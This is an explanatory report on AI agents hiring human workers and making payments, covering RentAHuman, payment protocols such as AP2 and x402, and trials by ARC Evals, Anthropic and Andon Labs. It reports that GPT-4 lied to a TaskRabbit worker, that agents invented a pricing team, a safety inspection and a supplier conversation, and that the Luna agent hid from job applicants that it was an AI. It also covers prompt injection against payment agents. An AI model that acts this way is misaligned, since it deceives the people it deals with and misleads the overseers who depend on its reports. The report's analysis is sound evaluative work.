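An agent called "Clawdia" posted one of the 14 on-site tasks through MCP. In the main text, Mehta and Deshkumar describe the task as a time-sensitive delivery of a specific item to a specific person at a named place in Barcelona, "with no apparent human review". They call it a complete pipeline from an API to the physical world.

The appendix quotes part of the listing. The worker was to "meet him today at exactly 19:30 CET" at the door of a venue, holding a cold soft drink.

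The agent that posted this listing may well have been getting its user a drink. If so, the man at the door was the user, who probably knew about the order and may have asked for it as a joke or a demonstration. Alternatively, the agent or somebody using it may have been checking whether a particular man would be at a particular door at half past seven. The wording fits both explanations, and nothing in the study shows which is right. "No apparent human review" means only that the listing doesn't mention any, and a listing normally wouldn't.

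Both coders marked the task as relevant to security, so it counts as a case of perfect agreement, but they agreed only on what the task could be used for. Mehta and Deshkumar say the seven rules caught every listing the coders had marked. None of those rules covers requests to meet someone, however, so it is unclear which one caught this task.

The worker has even less to go on than the coders did. A sensible worker might ask who the man is and whether he is expecting a drink. A platform could require the customer to answer both questions in the listing whenever a task involves approaching a named person. This would help when the task is innocent, because the customer could answer easily, and it would at least force a dishonest customer to lie in writing.

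### What workers know about the customer

The worker in Barcelona could see the name "Clawdia" and the usual label "human", but not who or what was using them. According to RentAHuman's later developer guide, the software that posts a task fills in this label itself. The guide's examples use the accurate label "clawdbot", but the guide describes no check on whether the label is true.

RentAHuman already records whether a bounty came through the website, an API key or MCP, and Mehta and Deshkumar used this information to sort the listings. They recommend showing it to workers, which would take very little programming and no help from the customer. However, the label "posted through MCP" wouldn't show whether anyone has read the task. A worker standing outside a locked building with a parcel would probably find it more useful to have the phone number of a person who can answer questions.

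Display names do little to identify who is behind an account. The account that posted 20 bounties changed its display name twice, and the developer guide explains how an agent can create several identities and switch between them. Each identity has a cryptographic key, which RentAHuman says makes impersonation impossible. The key can show that two messages came from the same account, but not whose account it is.

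Some workers won't mind, since they joined the site to work for an AI. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found no mention of insurance or worker protection on the website, so even these workers need to know which person or company to pursue if they get hurt or don't get paid.

### Sign-ups and paid work

RentAHuman's best-known numbers are counts of people who want work. The Decoder reported the founder's claim of 10,000 users within 48 hours. Wilkins noted in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work* that the site's own counter had risen from 73,000 to 377,000 in about a week. By 20 February the total was 539,000.

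Demand for these workers was much lower than supply. Financial Express found about 164,000 people on the site's counters and 81 agents posting jobs, or about 2,000 people per agent. The counters also showed 11,009 bounties, but that figure probably counts openings for workers rather than listings. When Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the home page showed 12,049 bounties, exactly the number of openings in the 303 listings they found. A single request for 500 people to follow a social media page would have added 500 to the count. Many of the listings weren't jobs. Wilkins found people using the board to advertise themselves, including someone who just wrote "I do anything" and a Swiss architect.

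Workers had filled 0.8% or 2.4% of the places, depending on which of the study's figures is right. Both rates understate how much hiring took place on the site, because a few huge listings account for most of the places. Of the 303 listings, 85 were assigned, partly filled or complete. However, 35 of the 37 complete listings had no worker on record, so 50 listings, or about one in six, had clearly led to a hire.

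Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that those 35 customers took the work and never paid. One of the two had applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, and had followed the page and sent a screenshot with the application. The customer never accepted the application, so no payment was due. Escrow doesn't protect workers at this stage because they haven't been hired yet. One unpaid follow is weak evidence that the practice is widespread, though, and some of the 35 customers may have been running tests or may have closed the job after changing their minds.

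The risk remains. According to its current guide, RentAHuman lets customers who want photographs, videos or documents have workers upload them immediately instead of applying first. This saves time, but the customer sees the work before deciding whether to accept the worker.

Reporters who tried the site did no better. Ars Technica's writer spent two days looking for work in February and earned nothing. In *I applied to work for an AI*, a Hindustan Times reporter applied to tell someone what cheese tastes like and hadn't been hired by the time of writing. Many of the jobs on the site involved holding up signs with specified wording. The Decoder had already reported one such offer, $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. A worker could earn money from the task, but it mainly served to publicize the idea of agents hiring people.

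The site's early income may have come largely from the workers. In *RentAHuman*, a company profile by the site's investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks but doesn't say where it came from. Hindustan Times found that workers could pay $9.99 a month for a "verified" mark and a higher place in the listings. About 2,000 of these subscriptions would bring in $20,000 a month. Task fees would have been unlikely to bring in that much if workers had filled only 295 places at a median of $25.

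RentAHuman claimed 776,000 sign-ups by July 2026, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Its home page listed 787,000 profiles in late 2026, so growth seems to have slowed sharply. The page doesn't list the number of completed tasks. The site is still running. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), from October, describes the typical job as short.

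The business has also moved towards ordinary customers. The home page offers sign campaigns, comparisons of product designs, data collection and user testing, and its main button leads to a web form for people to fill in. According to Y Combinator, the company has three staff and is working on data collection for AI and robotics companies and on a laundromat managed by an AI. Although the marketplace is for agents, those using MCP can't order work through its continuing data-collection programmes.

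The organiser's agent would probably get plenty of applications for the concert job, since the median bounty in February attracted 29. But most of those were for jobs people could do from home. Putting up flyers takes someone nearby, and the site may have no users in a small town.

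## Payment, accounts and proof of who authorised the order

The concert organiser's agent has to pay the printer $47 and put $30 into escrow for the worker. A language model can't open a bank account, so the money comes from a person or a company, and a bank has usually checked who they are. Printers and task platforms mostly rely on the bank's check instead of doing their own. That check identifies the owner of the money but doesn't show what the owner told the agent to do with it.

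### Four ways to give an agent money

The easiest way for an agent to pay is with a card its user has already saved. Since November 2026, shoppers in Canada have been able to buy from some retailers inside Google's Gemini app with cards stored in Google Wallet, while the retailer remains the seller (Search Engine Journal, *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*, 2026). In the US, Gemini can pay with Visa and Mastercard tokens, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). A token replaces the card number, so a thief who steals it from one shop can't easily use it elsewhere.

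A virtual card is a card number with no plastic card, often with its own spending limit. *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) recounts that Stripe released software in November 2024 that lets agents issue and use such cards. If the organiser gives the agent a card with a $50 limit, a $90 printing charge will fail regardless of the model's output. If only the agent uses the card, the organiser also gets a separate list of the agent's purchases.

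The print shop, however, sees an ordinary card payment and can't tell that the customer is an agent. Mastercard wants agents to use its Agent Pay tokens, which let both the shop and the bank see that an agent is paying. It told analysts that it does not support one-time virtual card numbers as a solution (The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*). Mastercard also sees room to charge for new uses of its tokens, so safety isn't its only reason for preferring them.

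An agent that works for a business may order on the company's account and leave the finance staff to pay the invoice. Opening the account can require a human's signature or electronic ID. The agents that Andon Labs put in charge of businesses encountered this requirement. Once the account is open, any person or software with the login can usually place orders.

The agent can also hold a wallet of stablecoins such as USDC. Creating a wallet requires no identification, although exchanges normally check the identity of people who buy coins from them. Seslow (2026), in *My AI Agent Bought My Own Digital Product*, describes sending an agent to buy a $49 pack of graphics from his own website. The agent found the product, created an order marked with its own ID, and checked that the money had arrived. Seslow writes that there was no human in the checkout loop, but he also says he sent the USDC by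 hand from his Coinbase account.

| Means of payment | Who has checked whose identity | Who can stop or reverse a payment | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved card | The bank has checked the cardholder | The cardholder can block the card or dispute a charge; the shop can refund it | The bank's statement and the shop's order |
| Virtual card with a limit | The card issuer has checked the person or business behind the account | As for a saved card; the issuer also declines anything over the limit | A separate list of the agent's purchases |
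| Company account | The bank has checked the company; a supplier may have checked its credit | Finance staff can refuse an invoice, perhaps after the goods have arrived | The invoice and the login that placed the order |
| Stablecoin wallet | Possibly nobody; an exchange has checked whoever bought the coins there | Nobody can reverse a completed transfer, though the seller can send the money back | A public entry with two wallet addresses and an amount |

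Card disputes work best when a stranger has used the card. If the organiser complains that the agent ordered the wrong flyers, the printer can show a valid card, the right delivery address and an order from the organiser's own account. The bank would need evidence of what the organiser had approved, which an ordinary card payment doesn't include.

### The Agent Payments Protocol, step by step

Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to supply this evidence. More than 60 firms supported the launch in September 2025, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal (PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*). AP2 is built around mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. The signature lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key approved the record and that nobody has changed it since.

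The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. If the organiser is present, the flyer order works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket on the printer's system. The printer signs a record of the basket, which contains 200 flyers and delivery for $47.
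2. The agent chooses one of the organiser's cards from a credential provider, such as a digital wallet.
3. The agent drafts a checkout mandate for the basket and a payment mandate with the printer's name, the amount and the card.
4. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary code and not by a model, shows both drafts to the organiser. The organiser approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs them.
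5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and gives the agent a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the printer, which compares the mandate with the basket. The printer's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase and takes the money.
7. The printer and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code that software calculates from the printer's signed basket. If somebody alters the basket or tries to use the payment mandate for a different basket, the codes no longer match.

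The fourth step is a real checkpoint, but the wrong date may still get through. AP2's documentation includes a sample confirmation screen for buying a pet rabbit, with the shop's name, the total, and a table of names, quantities and prices. The same screen for the concert would list 200 flyers at $38 but not the date. AP2 lets merchants decide what their signed baskets contain, so a printer could add a preview of the flyer. The organiser would then see the date, and the signature would cover that design.

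### Buying the flyers while the organiser is out

AP2 also lets the agent buy things while the organiser is away. The organiser signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished basket. They might allow 200 flyers from either of two printers for up to $50. Before the organiser signs, the agent has to state its interpretation of the request. It later assembles the basket and signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key, which the open mandates name. The printer and the credential provider check the closed mandates against the organiser's limits. A printer that isn't sure it can meet the request can require the organiser to come back and confirm.

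Ordinary code enforces these limits, as it does the cap on pieces in the lob-mcp connector. AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it tells developers to treat every model as a potential attacker. Even if text planted on a printer's website leads the agent to choose expensive paper, the order can't exceed $50.

A developer still has to write the limit correctly, and the documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment in cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Another gives 20000 for a $199 pair of trainers, which must mean $200. If the organiser's software writes $50 as 5000 and the software checking it reads this as dollars, the agent can spend $5,000. The opposite mistake would set the limit at 50 cents, which the organiser would notice quickly.

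An agent could also place the same order twice. AP2 forbids agents from using one open mandate to approve several purchases unless the mandate allows repeats, and recommends that ordinary code in the agent's software enforce this. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. Preventing a duplicate flyer order therefore depends partly on how carefully the developer built the agent.

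The specification also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its example mandates last an hour. In the concert chain, the agent hires the worker before it orders the printing, and applicants may take more than an hour to reply. The organiser would have to sign a mandate that lasts for days, or wait to sign the printing mandate until the agent has found a worker.

### What a bank could later prove

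If the organiser sees the $47 charge and denies approving it, the payment mandate would show that a particular key was used to approve $47 to this printer from this card, and that the approval was for one specific basket. It would not show what was in the basket, so the bank would also need the checkout mandate, which the printer and the agent have. The matching hash proves that the two mandates belong together, so the printer can't present a different basket afterwards.

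What the mandates prove depends on whose key signed them. In one version of AP2, the user has a digital credential from an issuer such as a bank and signs with their own key. In the other, the agent provider signs for the user after its screen has recorded their consent. In that case, the bank can prove only that the provider vouched for the organiser's approval. If the organiser says the screen never appeared, the bank has to decide whether to trust the provider.

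The bank also has to obtain the other half of the evidence, the checkout mandate. AP2's specification doesn't cover how long companies must keep mandates or how anyone retrieves them, though it says an automatic way to request a checkout mandate would be very useful. If the printer has deleted its copy by the time the organiser complains, the hash in the bank's record is of little help.

Signatures don't protect anything that happened before the organiser signed. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Mandate* that a valid mandate may not reflect what the user wanted if somebody manipulated the information the agent used to draft it. They built their own system to demonstrate this because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2. Their work is good evidence of a gap in the design, but it doesn't show how often anyone exploits it.

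### What the flyer mandate leaves open

For the flyers, a mandate shows only that the organiser, or a provider acting for them, allowed the agent to buy 200 flyers from this printer for no more than $50. This would resolve many ordinary disputes, such as a charge for 2,000 flyers or a payment to a printer the organiser had never approved.

AP2's limits cover merchants, items, amounts, payment methods, dates and how often the agent may pay, but not what the order is for. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but software must be able to check whether an order meets each one. "No more than $50" is easy to check, but a printer's software would struggle with "only to advertise the concert", particularly if the flyer just says "Friday, 8 p.m., free entry".

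The mandate also doesn't cover what the agent will ask the next service to do. If the task platform accepted mandates too, the organiser would probably have to sign a separate one for the worker's $30 fee. AP2 has a budget limit for repeated payments, but its method for checking a list of approved items can't split one mandate between two baskets. Only the agent's software would connect the two mandates, just as only the agent's conversation connects the basket and the job.

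### Other payment systems and their use in late 2026

The x402 protocol is simpler. It is named after 402, the web's code for "payment required". When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with this code and a price. The agent sends the request again with a signed payment, which the server or a helper company checks and collects. The signature shows that the payment was signed with a wallet's key, but it doesn't necessarily show that a person approved the purchase. Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol, which PostalForm accepts, works similarly but supports several payment methods.

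OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol is closer to a normal checkout. The merchant keeps the official copy of the basket, and the agent receives a payment token that works only for a set amount, merchant, checkout session and period. These limits protect the organiser from a printer that tries to charge twice the price. The protocol produces less evidence than AP2 of what the organiser saw and approved, because the token restricts the payment but isn't a statement signed by the user.

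Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, tested all four systems with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of messages that break a chosen rule. One such rule is that a single payment approval can't pay for two things. Across 86 tests, they reproduced 46 known problems or benchmark cases and found 40 undocumented inconsistencies. In general, each step was valid, but the combined result didn't match what the user had authorised. Most of these findings concern models built from the written specifications, so some may never affect a real shop. Jiang and colleagues confirmed ten of them with working code or other practical checks.

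The card networks are adapting their existing systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires companies to register and verify their agents, and ties each token to an individual user. A related record called Verifiable Intent stores what the buyer wanted. The Paypers' *Mastercard launches Agent Pay for Machines* describes another service, for small automatic payments, that gives every agent an identity and enforces its spending limit in software. Visa is preparing its own version, Visa Intelligent Commerce.

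The figures for adoption are hard to compare:

| System | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| x402 | More than 75 million payments in 30 days, by its own count |
| AP2 | No complete public deployment that researchers could find by August |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | In use, but OpenAI has retreated from checkout inside its app |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Live with partners such as Shopify; volumes not yet significant |
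| Visa's programme for merchants and payment firms | More than 140 participants, still testing |

The x402 figure, which Jiang and colleagues cite, is by far the largest, but it counts payments, not customers or dollars. One program buying data every few seconds would make tens of thousands of payments a day. The figure also doesn't separate payments for letters, flyers and other physical goods from the rest.

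According to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *Gap says it will launch checkout within Googles Gemini*, OpenAI made deals with Walmart and Etsy before dropping plans for checkout directly in the app. Visa's number, from its own announcement on 18 November (Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*), counts companies that have joined a test. Vietnam Investment Review's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale AI commerce in Asia-Pacific* reports that merchants in Asia were still asking how to recognise a trusted agent, even though more than 100 banks and other card issuers there had already joined an earlier phase.

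Google added purchases with spending caps to Gemini's task mode in November, according to Newsroom America. It is unclear whether those purchases use AP2 mandates. Most people who let an agent buy something in late 2026 probably still used a saved card, with no signed record of what they had asked for.

### Joining the records afterwards

If the owner of a noticeboard complains about the flyers, somebody has to work out who was responsible. Each company involved has accurate records, but they use different labels:

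| Who has the record | How it labels the customer | What else it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Printer | An email address and an order number | The artwork, the delivery address and the $47 charge |
| Task platform | The agent's display name and a bounty number | The task, the worker and the $30 fee |
| Payment company | A customer number, with a different card token for each shop | Both charges, but not the artwork or the task |
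| Agent provider | A user account and a conversation number | The organiser's instructions and both orders |

The printer's row and the task platform's row have no details in common. With tokens, the two companies may not even have the same card number on file. An investigator would have to look for other matches. The concert is an easy case, because the printer sent the flyers to the worker's home and the worker can say who hired them. A one-page letter from PostalForm is harder to trace, because searching a payment company's records for $3.40 might return hundreds of orders.

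The agent provider's record can connect the other evidence, if the record exists and the investigator can get it. The provider may need a court order before it hands over a customer's conversations. If the organiser runs the agent on a home computer, the full record may exist only there, and the organiser can delete it.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives a simpler example. Someone tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one. The retailer can show an order from the user's account, the agent provider can show the instruction and the payment company can show the charge, but none of these records links the charge to the task. The retailer did nothing wrong, because the agent had valid permission to use the account, perhaps granted weeks earlier, and the agent provider never passed on the instruction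 not to buy.

### Agent identifiers and the privacy objection

Luitel proposes a reference number for each task. The agent provider would turn the user's request into limits that other companies' software can check, and the user would approve them. The provider would then sign a record that links the user's account, the agent and the task. Every request would include the reference number, and every company would keep it in its records. In the shirt example, the retailer would check the signed record at checkout, find that it prohibits buying and refuse the order.

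For the flyers, the printer and the task platform would both store the same reference. This would not have corrected the date, but an investigator could use it to match the orders in minutes, even if the limits had been too loose to stop them.

The objection is that investigators would not be the only ones able to use such a label. A printer and a task platform that share a reference can work out that the person who ordered the flyers also hired somebody to put them up. That hardly matters for a concert, but people also print political leaflets and letters about their health, and a permanent number for each user or agent would let companies build a history of that person's or agent's activity across many shops.

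Luitel proposes making the reference random and short-lived, and showing it only to companies involved in the task. This deals with the long history, since next month's order would have a new reference. The printer and the platform could still match their records of this order, which is the purpose of the reference. Nobody must be able to reuse it for a new task, but companies need to keep it in their records. If they deleted it after a week, it would be gone before most complaints arrived.

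AP2 instead protects privacy by showing the goods to the printer and the payment to the payment companies. If there is a dispute, the hash links the two. The agent must also hide any limits that a company doesn't need to check, so the first printer doesn't learn that the organiser approved a second one. This is a good compromise for a single purchase, but extending it to a chain would require another hash that both the printer and the platform store, and a rule about who may use it to join their records.

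Stablecoins do badly both at keeping the organiser's payments private and at showing investigators who the organiser is. The payment record is public, so anyone who links a wallet address to the organiser can see every payment it has ever made. Without that link, an investigator has only an address and an amount.

Registering agents, as Mastercard does, would identify the company behind each one, but it works less well for someone who builds their own agent, because there is no separate provider to register or sign for it. AP2's version that uses a bank credential suits this case better, since the bank vouches for the user whichever agent they use. A dishonest user could still split a chain into two tasks and get a separate reference for each. An investigator would then need the bank or provider to reveal that the same person was behind both.

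There is no agreed common standard yet. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body, announced working groups on how agents prove their identity and authority, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, published its own framework and asked for comments by 30 September (Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*).

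US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. Luitel reports that it would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. It would not expressly require records that connect one company's systems to another's. NIST had already published a draft paper on agent identity in February, but its first project covers agents that work inside a single organisation. NIST has deferred work on agents like the organiser's, which deals with a printer and a task platform but operates outside both organisations.

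## What happened when agents ran whole chains

The concert example is invented, but agents have hired real workers and bought real goods in several trials since 2023. People who describe these trials often credit the agent with steps that a person carried out, so the trials are useful as evidence only when it is clear who did what.

### GPT-4 and the Taskrabbit worker

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a short excerpt from a test in which the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA. The evaluators who ran the test later released a longer transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*. It confirms the lie but contradicts much of the rest of the story that spread from the excerpt, in which GPT-4 ran into the CAPTCHA, had the idea of hiring a human to solve it, and succeeded by lying.

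ARC Evals (now METR) was testing whether a model could acquire resources and keep itself running without human help. The agent that dealt with the worker had a Taskrabbit login, a false name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. Its instructions for this run were to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. Another copy of the model may have written those instructions, since agents in the test could delegate tasks to copies of themselves.

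The agent also had no browser. It wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out by hand and described the page to it in text. ARC Evals says the researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was unclear.

With this help, the agent offered $20 for the job, picked a Tasker from the list, and supplied an email address and password. The Tasker opened the account about 15 minutes after first saying hello.

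When the agent tried to log in to 2Captcha, it met another CAPTCHA. The model planned to pass the problem to a copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. The researcher replaced this step with a reminder that the Tasker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The agent went back to the Tasker only after the researcher wrote this step, which led to the famous exchange.

The Tasker solved one CAPTCHA from a screenshot, but the site showed another. The Tasker then asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. The transcript marks only the earlier hint as human-written, so the model came up with the lie itself. But the researcher typed the lie into the chat, and so saw it before the Tasker did and could have stopped it, but the test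 was meant to find out what the model would do.

The Tasker also solved the second CAPTCHA, but it had timed out by the time the agent returned to the login page. The researcher didn't want to press the Tasker further and ended the test, so the agent never got into the account.

The evaluators paid for the job. The Tasker had already reported an hour's work when the agent asked for help with the CAPTCHAs, so the Tasker received only a 10% tip and a five-star review for the extra work. Nobody in the transcript tells the Tasker that the customer was a model.

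ARC Evals helped the agent to explore abilities just beyond those of current models. In later tests, it stopped helping agents that got stuck. The test is good evidence that a model could write a job description a stranger would accept and would lie to that stranger without anyone suggesting it, but it doesn't provide good evidence that GPT-4 could have run the chain alone.

### A small shop in Anthropic's office

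In spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging system. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents by giving them businesses to run.

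Claudius also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers, but it didn't send real emails. Andon played the wholesaler without telling the model. Claudius decided what to order and what to charge, and Andon's employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

Claudius was reasonably good at finding suppliers, including two for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful substances. It was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to people who pestered it. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

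On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another company to do the restocking. Andon was running the trial, but in an ordinary business a supplier might have lost a contract over a conversation that never took place. The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

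The losses came out of the shop's balance, and Anthropic's employees got some of the money back in the form of cheap metal cubes.

Anthropic then ran a second phase with better tools and newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius became much better at finding stock and setting profitable prices, but customers could still take advantage of its eagerness to please. Wall Street Journal reporters talked another of these machines into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

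Reports conflict on whether the vending machines now make money. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, a French report on Andon's work, says that the best models were running the machine at Anthropic profitably by late 2025. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, a Russian report from September 2026, says that the businesses on Andon's software, which include vending machines, still lose money. Both could be right if the Anthropic machine was profitable but the businesses as a group were not.

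The French report also describes a trial from April 2026 in which Claude agents traded second-hand goods for 69 Anthropic employees. The agents made 186 deals worth about $4,000, with no human involved in the negotiations. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and prices clearly differed between them, but the participants couldn't tell. People with a weaker agent would have got worse prices without knowing it.

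### Seven machines and one human click

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers six models, more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff intervened regularly.

Andon had a person complete the final step of each purchase, which prevented at least one expensive mistake. Its software identified customers to the agent only by their Slack names. Some customers made a profile identical to an Andon employee's and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to place it. In another case, a customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked an agent to find new language algorithms. The agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing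 some, but a human reviewer stopped it.

People didn't review everything an agent promised. During a "happy hour", one agent offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Andon calls this a direct loss of $49,000, but the loss was only on paper, because the credit was a promise of future goods. The agent later described the $1,000 as a "major cash injection" that was keeping the business afloat, although the customer seems to have paid nothing. After asking Andon for guidance, the agent cancelled the happy-hour orders.

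Several agents also made up checks on their own work. One of Andon's founders asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it used Amazon. The agent described a program that filled a basket and stopped at the last page so that a human could place the order. The program did not exist, but the claim was plausible because Andon did require a person at that step. An agent running on a smaller OpenAI model claimed that a pricing team reviewed every price change, and gave four names when asked. The same model wrote a safety inspection report stating that a vending machine had no fire hazards, though nobody had inspected it.

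In each of these cases an Andon employee had asked a leading question, so the cases don't show how often agents would do this with ordinary customers. But owners checking on an agent will often ask leading questions too. The concert organiser might ask, "Did someone check the flyer before it went to print?" A reassuring reply would be weak evidence without a record from the printer or the platform.

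Andon's staff also read almost every exchange with customers, and separate models checked short stretches of the agents' messages for obvious misconduct. Andon admits that these models often lacked the context to tell whether a claim was true, so it also had a reasoning model go through longer stretches of the logs from time to time.

### Andon Market, San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and put an agent called Luna in charge. The company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its instructions were to make a profit while spending less than $100,000 (SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026)). Luna had a company card, internet access,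 a phone line, email and a view through the shop's security cameras.

Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. According to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, it also found painters on Yelp, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review. This is the closest real match to the concert chain because Luna hired strangers online to produce a physical result. Luna was in a better position than the organiser's agent because it had cameras in the room where the result would be.

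#### Hiring without saying who is hiring

Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone or on calls with its camera off, and hired two full-time workers. It didn't always tell applicants that they were talking to an AI. When one applicant said he couldn't see its face, Luna replied that it was an AI and didn't have one. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon's launch announcement, adds that Luna withheld that it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring.

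Mediafax's *Experiment. Pe o stradă din San Francisco a fost deschis primul magazin* reports that the two people who got the jobs learned at the start of the conversation that their boss would be an AI, and accepted. These accounts are compatible, but together they mean that the people affected by non-disclosure were the unsuccessful applicants. Some of them may have given up their time for an interview without ever finding out that a model was assessing them.

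Andon, not Luna, legally employs the workers. Fortune (2026) reports that they have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon sort out the pay.

#### Candles, empty shifts and missing money

Luna prepared the shop for its opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work. It later left too few people on duty for a busy weekend, and changed the rota after the staff discussed it. It also bought too many scented candles, which gave Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) its headline.

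Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told reporters that this was unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*), and they were right. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, and that half of that would go on rent.

The figures for its losses are rough. bzh.life reports that the shop had lost about $13,000 in April, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says it had spent that much. By September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes. But five months' rent accounts for $37,500 of that $40,000 drop, which leaves only $2,500 plus the takings to cover stock, painters, wages and the cost of running the model. A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday found no other customers. The $60,000 figure probably leaves out some of the rent or wages,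 in which case Andon has lost more than the screens in the shop indicate.

Luna applied for a loan. Mediafax reports that Luna got the loan because the budget had proved too small, but that is hard to reconcile with the $60,000 still left in September.

#### The first dismissal

In August, several outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months before, but the staff handbook was no longer in its memory. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but the worker kept arriving late.

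Andon's staff then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna recommended dismissal, and that people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. "AI fires human" is therefore misleading, because people prompted and approved the decision. Barmann (2026) also concludes, in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, that Luna's creators led it to that recommendation.

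Barmann describes how little control Luna had in the meantime. When the worker asked to buy snacks on the company card, Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought them anyway. On another occasion, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to mind the shop. A manager on the premises could have minded it in person.

Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. After the dismissal, Luna overcorrected by recommending a replacement who might have been underqualified and had missed the first interview.

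#### A worker who can see the whole business

Felix Carson, a clerk, told IEEE Spectrum in an interview that Slashdot quotes, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Luna dealt with suppliers and deliveries while he handled everything physical. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He sometimes ignored its instructions to check something in the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop unattended. He still considered it a decent manager and liked its flexibility about time off.

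Carson is a better safeguard than a worker hired through a task platform. He knows that he is working for a shop, can see what it needs, and is guaranteed his pay even if he refuses a silly instruction. But he can't stop an order that Luna places overnight, because he sees only the boxes that arrive.

In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted in reply to sceptics, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to ask "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. One sceptic had asked for logs showing which decisions humans had made, a sensible request given that earlier Andon agents had invented a pricing team and an inspection.

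### Andon Café, Stockholm

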